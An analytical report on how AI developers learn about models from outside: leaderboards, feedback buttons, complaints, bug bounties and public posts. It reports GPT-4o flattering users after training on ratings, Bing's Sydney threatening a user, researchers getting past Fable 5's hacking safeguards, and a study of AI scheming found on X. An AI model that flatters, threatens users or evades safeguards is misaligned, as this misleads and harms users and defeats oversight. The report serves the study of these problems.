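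Arena also objected that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. By Arena's own analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new votes come in. Arena added that all developers could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its rules in March 2024. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

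Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. Arena's 11 points are about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also allow for variants that differ in quality. Some of the gain then lasts because visitors prefer the chosen variant, and Arena regards that lasting part as a real improvement in the model.

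The version of Llama 4 that did so well on Arena was not the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". According to Surge AI, a data company, when someone asked this version for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the question. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in criticising amateur ratings, also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

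Arena still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to ban withdrawals and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena now marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, and removes the mark once enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

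### How well hidden tests reveal capabilities

Votes are a poor way to discover capabilities. They show which answer someone preferred, usually after a short exchange, but not why. A rating also averages over everything visitors ask, so a rare ability hardly affects it. If one prompt in a thousand asks for something only the new model can do, and the model wins all of those comparisons instead of half, its overall win rate rises by 0.05 percentage points and its rating by about a third of a point. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error in the win rate is more than sixty times as large as that increase.

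The prompts are more informative, because they show what people want from a model and where it fails. OpenRouter's prompts are probably better for this than Arena's. On OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page, coding agents dominated the list of apps that sent the model the most text, and their tasks tend to be longer than an Arena chat. But few large companies are likely to take part, because the test may be over by the time they have approved an unnamed model for use with their own code and data.

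Most of the interesting observations about hidden models came from people who posted what they found as well as voting. Willison asked related questions whose answers he knew, and Batzoglou ran a full benchmark. Such testing is easy when users can choose the model, as they could with gpt2-chatbot at first, and much harder when they must wait for it to appear in a battle. The developer also has to notice these posts, so a hidden test works best when staff follow public discussion while it runs.

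### What users are told about their prompts

According to the help page of LMArena (now Arena), the site may share visitors' conversations or post them publicly, but never in a way that links them to the user. Arena's current policy adds that the site uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before sharing. This removal presumably doesn't apply to prompts sent to a developer's own server for a response, and visitors who use an unnamed model can't know which company receives their prompts.

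OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated in September, is more explicit. Users get free access in return for their content, which OpenRouter may pass to the unnamed developer with a scrambled identifier in place of the user's identity. Each model's page must state whether the developer will train on that content. For Ox Alpha, OpenRouter said the developer kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, emphasised zero data retention, so users received conflicting information.

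The agreement also forbids users from bypassing a hidden model's safeguards or "publicly disseminat[ing] confidential technical information" about its performance. It doesn't define "confidential", so a cautious user might keep quiet about a surprising result, and the developer would then have to find it in the logs.

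## Feedback buttons, complaints and user interviews

After a model's release, users can give its developer direct feedback by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, sending a bug report, writing to customer support or taking part in an interview. Unlike bug bounties, most of these channels pay nothing, so they depend on users who are pleased or annoyed enough to respond.

### What the developer receives

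When a user of Claude clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It doesn't store raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat, and it removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation. According to a passage of Anthropic's policy quoted on the blog Key Discussions, the company may train models on the feedback but does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

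Similarly, an employee of a business customer who rates an answer may give Anthropic permission to train on a conversation it would not otherwise have used. Anthropic's *Managing user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that owners of a business account can switch the buttons off. Anthropic then receives no feedback from that company's staff through the buttons.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, collects feedback in two ways. The /feedback command, also known as /bug, sends Anthropic a transcript of the session, which the company keeps for five years. A pop-up survey that asks "How is Claude doing this session?" records only the rating, though Anthropic may then ask for permission to look at the transcript. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, said that staff who receive a bug report can see the conversation but not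 the rest of the user's code. The conversation may still contain a lot of code, because the agent reads files into it as it works.

A support message contains only what the user decides to write. A customer service agent usually reads it first and has to decide whether to pass it on, though the agent may know little about the model.

### Why ratings seldom reveal a new ability

A rating shows whether a user liked an answer, but not whether the model did something unexpected. Users press the same button when the model does something nobody thought possible as when it gives them a good recipe.

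As a hypothetical example, suppose that one conversation in 100,000 contains a discovery about the model's capabilities, and that users give a thumbs-up in 10% of those conversations and 1% of all others. Out of a million conversations, ten would contain a discovery. About one of those ten would get a thumbs-up, as would about 10,000 other conversations. Staff would have to read through all of these to be sure of finding the one discovery, and they would still miss the other nine.

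Developers mostly use ratings in bulk, to compare versions of a model or to train the next one. A conversation can therefore influence the model without any employee having read it.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that ratings can mislead badly. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the rollout.

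The ratings had probably helped cause the problem. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals, which made the model more likely to write the kinds of answers people had liked, and people sometimes like agreeable answers best. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

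OpenAI's trial with a small number of users also went well. They seemed to like the model, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. But the model had been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a trial that counted those ratings was a poor check on it.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length and judge how it behaves. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and the results of its other tests looked good. It decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease.

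By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to block releases when testers object, even if trial results look good, and to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.

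OpenAI also said it had only then fully recognised how people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It took a public failure for OpenAI to grasp this, even though users had been rating the model's answers all along.

### An early complaint about Bing

A written complaint can describe a problem exactly and still not reach anyone who can act on it. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which some users called Sydney after its internal code name, soon became notorious for belligerent replies. It later emerged that a user in India had described the same behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022.

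The evidence for this is good. Fortune (2023) found the exchange still online after the launch, and Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, links to an archived copy that is still available now that the forum is gone. The user reported that the chatbot had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". The Star (2023) reported that when asked how to give feedback, the chatbot replied that it did not learn from feedback and was "perfect and superior".

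The customer service agent who answered the post asked whether it was about "a Bing issue". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) also reports that Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said after the launch that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had missed some cases. The Star reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix such responses, so others at the company may have known more.

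The complaint may also have concerned a more capable model than anyone on the forum realised. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, months before OpenAI announced the model. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. This user may still have been talking to an earlier model, since Microsoft had said in 2023 that Sydney was based on earlier models. But neither the user nor, apparently, the support agent knew which model it was, so they could hardly have recognised a new ability.

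### Claude's faults in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. They were right. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run the models:

- One sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
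- Another corrupted the output of three models, for four days in two of them and for just over a week in the third.
- The last was an error in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not at first connect the rise with a routine change to its infrastructure, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

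Anthropic's own tests had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Engineers then needed to see conversations that had gone wrong. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its internal privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. A thumbs-down was therefore useful mainly because it let an engineer look at the conversation. Anthropic promised to make its tests more sensitive and to develop tools for investigating users' reports while preserving privacy.

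### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

The next case took longer, although many of the people complaining were professional programmers. In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to report that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic started investigating early that month but did not publish a full explanation until 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

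| Introduced | Change | Effect | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
| 16 April | New instructions limited Claude to 25 words between uses of tools | Worse code | 20 April |

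Anthropic had made the first change deliberately and announced it inside the program, but it needed users to tell it that the trade-off was a bad one. When they complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the new default. One user who hadn't noticed the change wrote on Hacker News that they had lost about a day of work because of it.

The bug of 26 March was harder to find. It had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of testing. Two unrelated experiments then made it difficult for engineers to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause once they started looking. Anthropic had tested the new instructions of 16 April for several weeks without seeing a problem. It found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set during the investigation.

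Anthropic also found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and that a fault triples this rate in one session out of twenty. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, which is easy to miss if it already varies from week to week. Analysts could see the fault much more clearly by separating the affected sessions, but they would first need to know what those sessions had in common.

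Some users did their own analysis. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic collects bug reports for Claude Code. The complaint's data came from 6,852 session files stored on a user's own machine, and *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports the results. Claude read 6.6 files per edit early in the year but only 2.0 by March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

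These shifts are large, but they don't fit Anthropic's explanation very well. The number of files read per edit was already falling in mid-February, before any of Anthropic's three changes, and the data end on 1 April, before the last of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms match Anthropic's three causes closely, which seems too generous. The analysis also has weaknesses. Claude wrote it, it covers only a few projects, and the user had greatly increased the number of sessions running at once just as quality seemed to fall.

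Cherny answered within days. He disputed part of the analysis, because a change to the display had hidden Claude's reasoning from the stored files without reducing it. He also asked dissatisfied users to file bug reports and post the reference numbers. One user sent five, and Cherny read the transcripts. Claude had been set to high effort throughout, so the new default wasn't the cause. But Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up. Cherny suspected a feature from February that lets the model decide how long to think, and suggested turning it off. The user did, and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's final explanation doesn't list that feature among the causes, so it's still unclear whether it contributed.

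The exchange shows that a complaint is much more useful with a transcript. Anthropic said that users who sent transcripts or posted specific, reproducible examples had helped it find and fix the problems. Other users felt that the company had not believed them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems.

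Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and gradually introduce any change that might make the model less intelligent. It has opened an account on X to explain its decisions.

### What this implies for new abilities

All four cases concern faults or bad behaviour rather than new abilities. These channels probably work best for faults, because a fault annoys many people at once and they can compare the model with how it behaved last week. Even so, Anthropic took weeks to explain what was wrong with Claude Code, and the complaint about Bing had no effect. A user may discover a new ability in a single conversation, and has less reason to report it than a fault.

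Privacy controls make this difference larger. If engineers can readily open only the conversations that users submit, they will see many failures and few successes. Automated work makes reports of success rarer still, because there may be nobody watching, and an unexpected success could easily never be noticed. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that in automated pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed until several tasks later.

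New abilities can be easier to confirm than intermittent faults. An engineer may need thousands of requests to show that a model has become slightly worse, but if a user sends in a prompt that reliably makes the model do something it was thought incapable of, a few repetitions may be enough. The developer's main difficulty is getting users to send in such prompts.

### Asking users directly

Developers can get round this by asking users directly. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people about how they use AI. Researchers set the goals and review the interview plan the tool drafts. The tool then interviews each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. Afterwards, a researcher analyses the transcripts with the tool's help, and separate software groups the themes.

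For the first test, Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. All of them agreed to let Anthropic analyse and publish their interviews. Each had another main job, but Anthropic recruited them through websites where people do small paid tasks, so they may have been more experienced with AI, or keener on it, than most workers.

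Interviews can reveal things that chat logs don't contain, such as what people do with an answer afterwards. A photographer said that AI had cut the delivery time for edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three. An interviewer could learn about a model's capabilities from this by asking which tool the photographer used and how. But Anthropic mostly asked about work habits, attitudes and hopes. The scientists, for instance, described what they wished AI could do, and 91% wanted more help from it in their research. Such answers can help a developer decide what to build, but they don't show what its model can already do.

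People may also describe their own use of AI inaccurately. In the interviews, 65% said that they mainly worked together with AI, while 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations found that users did 47% of tasks together with Claude and handed over 49%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first pair are shares of people and the second are shares of tasks. Anthropic suggests that the two groups of users may have differed, that some interviewees may have used other companies' models for some tasks, and that people may revise an answer after the chat has ended. Some may have preferred to describe themselves as collaborators, especially when an AI was asking.

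A claim about a new ability would need the same caution. Someone who says that Claude solved a problem in their field may have done much of the work without realising it, or may never have checked the answer. To check, the developer would need the original conversation, or at least the prompt.

Anthropic has since begun to connect the two kinds of evidence. For interviews completed since 23 March 2026, it may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Employees who need the answers for their work can read them, and Anthropic may share them with outside researchers or journalists if the person has agreed. It has also interviewed far more people, including 81,000 Claude users in a later study. But the interview tool runs only on the free and personal versions of Claude, so companies that build on Anthropic's developer interface are not invited, even though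 their engineers have the skill and motive to look for better techniques.

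## Bug bounties and rules for outside reports

Documenting a discovery properly can take hours, and few users will do it unpaid. A bug bounty encourages some of them by paying for reports of flaws. Google has run bounties for its software since 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI developers have adopted the practice, often through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, two companies that handle the reports.

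### The parts of a bounty

The rules of a bug bounty first have to define which findings qualify. Under the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code. It doesn't pay for harmful answers, invented facts or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. People can report those to a separate email address.

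The finder must also prove the flaw by describing steps that reproduce it and supplying a working demonstration. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. A similar rule for capability findings would make them easier to count.

Anthropic asks people who find a flaw to tell nobody else about it until they have written confirmation from the company. It supports their right to publish, but its policy sets no deadline for the confirmation and otherwise refers them to HackerOne's guidelines. They may still report similar flaws to other companies.

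Testing a company's systems can break its terms of use or the law, so bounties often include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise to people who, in its "sole determination", have acted in good faith, but it doesn't promise to leave their accounts open. The promise covers research into vulnerabilities, so someone probing a model for undocumented abilities can't be sure it applies to them.

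### Sums and scopes

The main programmes differ more in what they pay for than the similar names suggest. These are the latest published terms:

| Programme | What earns a reward | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in products and infrastructure | About $172,000 with bonuses | The public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents and other AI-specific abuse | $7,500 | The public |
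| OpenAI, biology | A prompt that defeats the biology safeguards | $50,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A technique that defeats the safeguards across many harmful questions | $35,000 | Vetted applicants |
| Google, AI products | Attacks on users' accounts and data, and similar flaws | $20,000 | The public |

OpenAI opened its security bug bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). The bounty excluded the content of prompts and answers because, as OpenAI put it in a statement quoted by TechTarget, model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". An engineer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, whereas changing how a model answers may require retraining it.

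*Security on the path to AGI* announced that OpenAI was raising its maximum bug bounty payout to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026) reported the latest increase, in November 2026, in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. According to Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, critical flaws now earn up to $30,000 and exceptional ones up to $100,000, so the new maximum of $172,000 depends on bonuses for quality, loyalty and special campaigns.

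OpenAI (2026) launched its separate safety bounty on 25 March for risks that aren't ordinary security flaws. The main example is an attacker's text that hijacks someone else's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum reward as $7,500, which OpenAI reserves for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested fixes.

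OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks privately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first vetted researcher to find one prompt that made the model answer all five biosafety questions. Participants had to keep everything confidential, including their findings. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. After 27 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI plans to include later models. Because OpenAI chooses the questions in advance, a winning prompt shows that the safeguards failed, not that the model knows more biology than OpenAI thought.

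Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has a similar design. The top reward was $15,000 in 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) and $25,000 in 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It is now $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The 2024 and 2025 rounds let participants attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed, so it could repair them before release.

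Bounties of this kind were rare until recently. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared seven developers in July 2025, it listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. It found no comparable programme at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Outside companies now offer prizes too. Kahn (2026) reported $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

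Google has always excluded jailbreaks from its bounty. Google (2023) also excluded factual errors, problems it already knew about, and harm that people could already do with other tools. When it created a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it again directed complaints about a model's answers to the feedback button. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the button records the context and the model version, which staff need to diagnose the behaviour. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the largest reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

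None of these programmes has a category for harmless new abilities. If a historian finds that a model can read a script it wasn't tested on, the discovery isn't a security flaw, a jailbreak or a harm for OpenAI's safety team to prevent. The historian can report it only through the thumbs-up button or customer support.

### What the bounties have brought in

OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, and 409 a year later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. It therefore rewarded about as many reports in its third year as in its first two combined. Most rewards are small. In the programme's first days, the average was $1,287.50, although most were between $200 and $300 (Fortune, 2023). By spring 2026, the three-month average was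 $590.95, according to DIGIT.

Google paid over $17 million across all its bounties in 2025, but by October of that year it had paid only about $430,000 in total for AI-related reports. An invitation-only event in Tokyo that April produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the total includes those rewards, almost all the money went to a few invited experts, and only about $30,000 went to outsiders through open reporting.

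OpenAI's safety bounty has produced much less than its security bounty. According to the forum post, it had rewarded six reports in total, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250. That is also the minimum, so every payment in that period must have been $250. The figures are plausible, because DIGIT had found two rewards averaging $500 on the programme's page a few days after the launch. But the post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. Counted from the announcement, the six rewards came in roughly three months rather than a year, which is a better rate but still low compared with about 17 a month for the security bounty.

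According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust. It also suggests that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. The number of rewards can't show which explanation is right. If the systems are robust, many attempts would fail. If few people know about the programme, there would be few submissions, and if OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly, it would reject many valid reports. To distinguish between these, OpenAI would need to publish how many submissions it receives and why it rejects them.

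The narrow scope probably explains part of the low total. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, which many hobbyists enjoy looking for. It may also pass a report to the security bounty, where a reward would presumably count towards that program's total instead. Google's event is weak evidence that robustness doesn't fully explain the low total. Well-paid experts found dozens of problems in one company's AI products, but the products and rules were different from OpenAI's.

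The post also criticises OpenAI for requiring that a problem occur at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's announcement applies that threshold only to hijacked agents, and the post itself quotes a rule that allows less reliable attacks if their effects are serious. The objection still has some force, because an attacker can easily make 20 attempts, and an attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

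### The report that took Fable 5 offline

An outside report from 2026 shows how easily people can confuse a safeguard failure with a capability finding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon got around them and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June on Fable 5 and a less restricted related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

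Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The safeguard had failed, but the outside report had revealed no new hacking ability. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though outsiders could repeat the comparison. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

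Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners so that companies and governments can judge such reports in the same terms. It scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily others could find the technique. If the jailbreak takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the report counts as merely informative. Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne channel for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, but has not announced a reward.

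### Proposals for flaw reports and safe harbour

Researchers had been asking for better rules well before this. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of use discouraged honest safety research, because a test of a model's safeguards can look just like misuse. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise matters a great deal because a researcher without an account can't finish the work or check whether the company has fixed the problem.

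*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), from the same group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way of passing each report to everyone it might affect. The last proposal matters because a jailbreak found in one company's model often works on others. OpenAI's biology bounty, by contrast, requires participants to keep any jailbreak they find confidential.

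The form would also help with capability findings, because staff need much the same details to reproduce a capability as a flaw. But it only covers flaws, so it would need another option for people reporting something good about a model.

Europe's code of practice limits publication delays, normally to 30 business days, but the limit protects only independent evaluators to whom a company gives access, not members of the public who send in bounty reports.

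### What a bounty for capability findings would need

A developer that paid for reports of surprising abilities would soon receive thousands of reports of unsurprising ones. Security bounties already have this problem. Internet Bug Bounty, a global programme, paused submissions amid a surge of AI-generated reports, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, attributes Google's freeze on its open-source bounty to the same problem.

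Some capability findings are easier to screen because they are prompts or procedures that software can test on new tasks before anyone reads the report. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 submissions are genuine, and that an automatic test passes 90% of those and 2% of the rest. That leaves 90 genuine reports and 198 false ones. A second test on different tasks, with the same pass rates, leaves 81 genuine reports and about 4 false ones. Staff then have about 85 reports to read, but the tests have rejected 19 genuine ones. This method only works where software can mark the answers, so it would suit a prompt for solving mathematics problems better than one for giving feedback on essays.

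Novelty is harder to test because only the developer knows which abilities it has already found. If it can reject any report as already known, finders will suspect that it does so to avoid paying. The developer could publish a list of documented abilities, or leave a dated list with a company such as HackerOne before the bounty opens. Reviewers could then adapt the first question on Anthropic's severity scale to ask how far a finding exceeds the developer's best recorded result for the same model, with similar tools and computing time.

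The reward could rise with the size of the improvement and the range of tasks it covers. Such a reward would probably attract hobbyists and academics more than businesses, which are unlikely to sell a competitive secret for a few thousand dollars. The developer would have to exclude dangerous fields such as weapons biology from the public offer, to avoid paying strangers to find out how much harm its model can do. Vetted researchers could look for dangerous abilities in a private programme, provided its rules let the developer pay them for finding new abilities as well as for breaking safeguards.

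## Monitoring public posts

Many people who would never fill in a bounty form will post a screenshot of a surprising answer on X or Reddit. The developer doesn't have to pay them, but one of its employees has to come across the post and recognise what it shows.

### Who reads the posts

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor public posts mainly to protect their reputations. OpenAI's job notice *Social Media Analyst* describes continuous monitoring of X, Reddit, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn for mentions of the company, its products and its executives. The analyst looks for early signs of "reputational or policy issues" and alerts the communications staff.

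Anthropic has advertised for people to set up a similar team. Its notice for a *Community Operations & Executive Escalations Manager* describes building "social listening infrastructure" from scratch, and its notice for a *Social Escalations Program Manager* lists experience writing search queries and designing alerts. The *Community & Executive Escalations Program Manager* role is a little closer to learning about the product, because it includes spotting recurring bugs behind what look like one-off complaints. Anyone hired may now do different work from what the notices describe.

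The staff best placed to recognise a capability finding seem to get their information from sources other than public posts. OpenAI has advertised for a *Technical Community Lead, Pro* to track shifts in "workflows, prompting strategies, and tool adoption" and explain them to its product and research teams. The role focuses on a group of advanced subscribers whom the company recruits and interviews, not on strangers' posts. Anthropic's job advert for a *Product Operations Manager, Feedback Loops* describes a company-wide system in which Claude tags, groups and summarises customers' feedback, which can then inform the priorities for training models. The advert lists sales and other field staff, customer support, early-access programmes and the products themselves as sources, but not public posts.

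The best-organised public source is GitHub, where programmers report bugs in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies use software to sort the reports.

Staff seem to monitor Hacker News and Reddit more out of personal habit, as Cherny, the head of Claude Code, did when he answered complaints on Hacker News. Anthropic's *Communications Manager, Claude Code* lists Hacker News, Reddit and Discord as places to talk to developers, but talking to them is different from systematically reading their posts. The evidence that the Codex team follows Reddit is weak because it comes from a brief interview summary on the site Video Highlight.

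Some of this reading is now automatic. In June 2026, Cherny said Claude Code was beginning to come up with its own ideas for features by scanning GitHub, Twitter and Slack. On many mornings, he found it had already written and tested the changes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

There is no public evidence that either company employs anyone to search public posts for undocumented abilities. There is also no public evidence of how closely staff read the companies' own forums or how many findings have come from posts.

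### From a post to a test

A developer that wanted to search public posts systematically could learn from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), although it studied a different problem. It searched X for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing goals that their users or developers didn't intend. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and had no access to any developer's logs.

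Monitoring starts with collecting posts. In one study, researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from the period 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The choice of search words matters a great deal, because a search for words that suggest shock will miss a post from a chemist who calmly mentions that a model has planned a difficult synthesis.

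A cheap language model then discarded 94.6% of the posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read these, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Its instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

Software then removed duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording and merging groups that described the same product doing the same thing within 60 days. The researchers checked 14 viral incidents by hand and ended up with 698 separate incidents. A developer looking for capability findings should also record how many people found the same thing independently. Independent discoveries are some evidence that a finding is real, but reposts of one screenshot are not.

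GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a feature that shows users up to three possible duplicates while they are still filling in the form for a new issue. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own searches for duplicates. Anthropic's tool summarises the report, runs several searches at once and filters out poor matches before it posts any links (Anthropic's *Find likely duplicate GitHub issues through parallel search and evidence filtering*).

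Staff then have to sort the claims into new abilities, better techniques, safeguard failures and losses of quality. Existing tools don't help much with the first two. OpenAI's *Codex Bug*, a set of instructions for handling reports about Codex, offers three next steps: check the report against the code, ask for more information, or explain why it isn't a bug. Under these instructions, a report that Codex did something remarkably well would presumably be treated as not a bug.

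If a claim looks promising, someone should ask its author for the whole transcript, the model version, the settings and tools, and the number of failed attempts. In Anthropic's repository for Claude Code, labels such as "needs-info" and "needs-repro" trigger a comment listing what is missing and how long the author has before the report closes. A link to a shared chat is better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can edit. Finally, an employee reruns the prompt several times on the same model version, which is usually enough to expose a lucky answer.

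### Why most flagged posts are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly false claims if true ones are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 100,000 posts about a model in a week and that 20 of them contain a real capability finding. If the classifier flags 95% of the real findings and 1% of the other posts, staff will receive 19 real findings and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged posts would contain a real finding, and reading them all at five minutes each would take about 85 hours.

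The general formula is:

genuine share of flagged posts = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all posts that contain a real finding, s the share of those posts the classifier flags, and f the share of other posts it flags by mistake. In the example, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000 for half of the flagged posts to contain a real finding.

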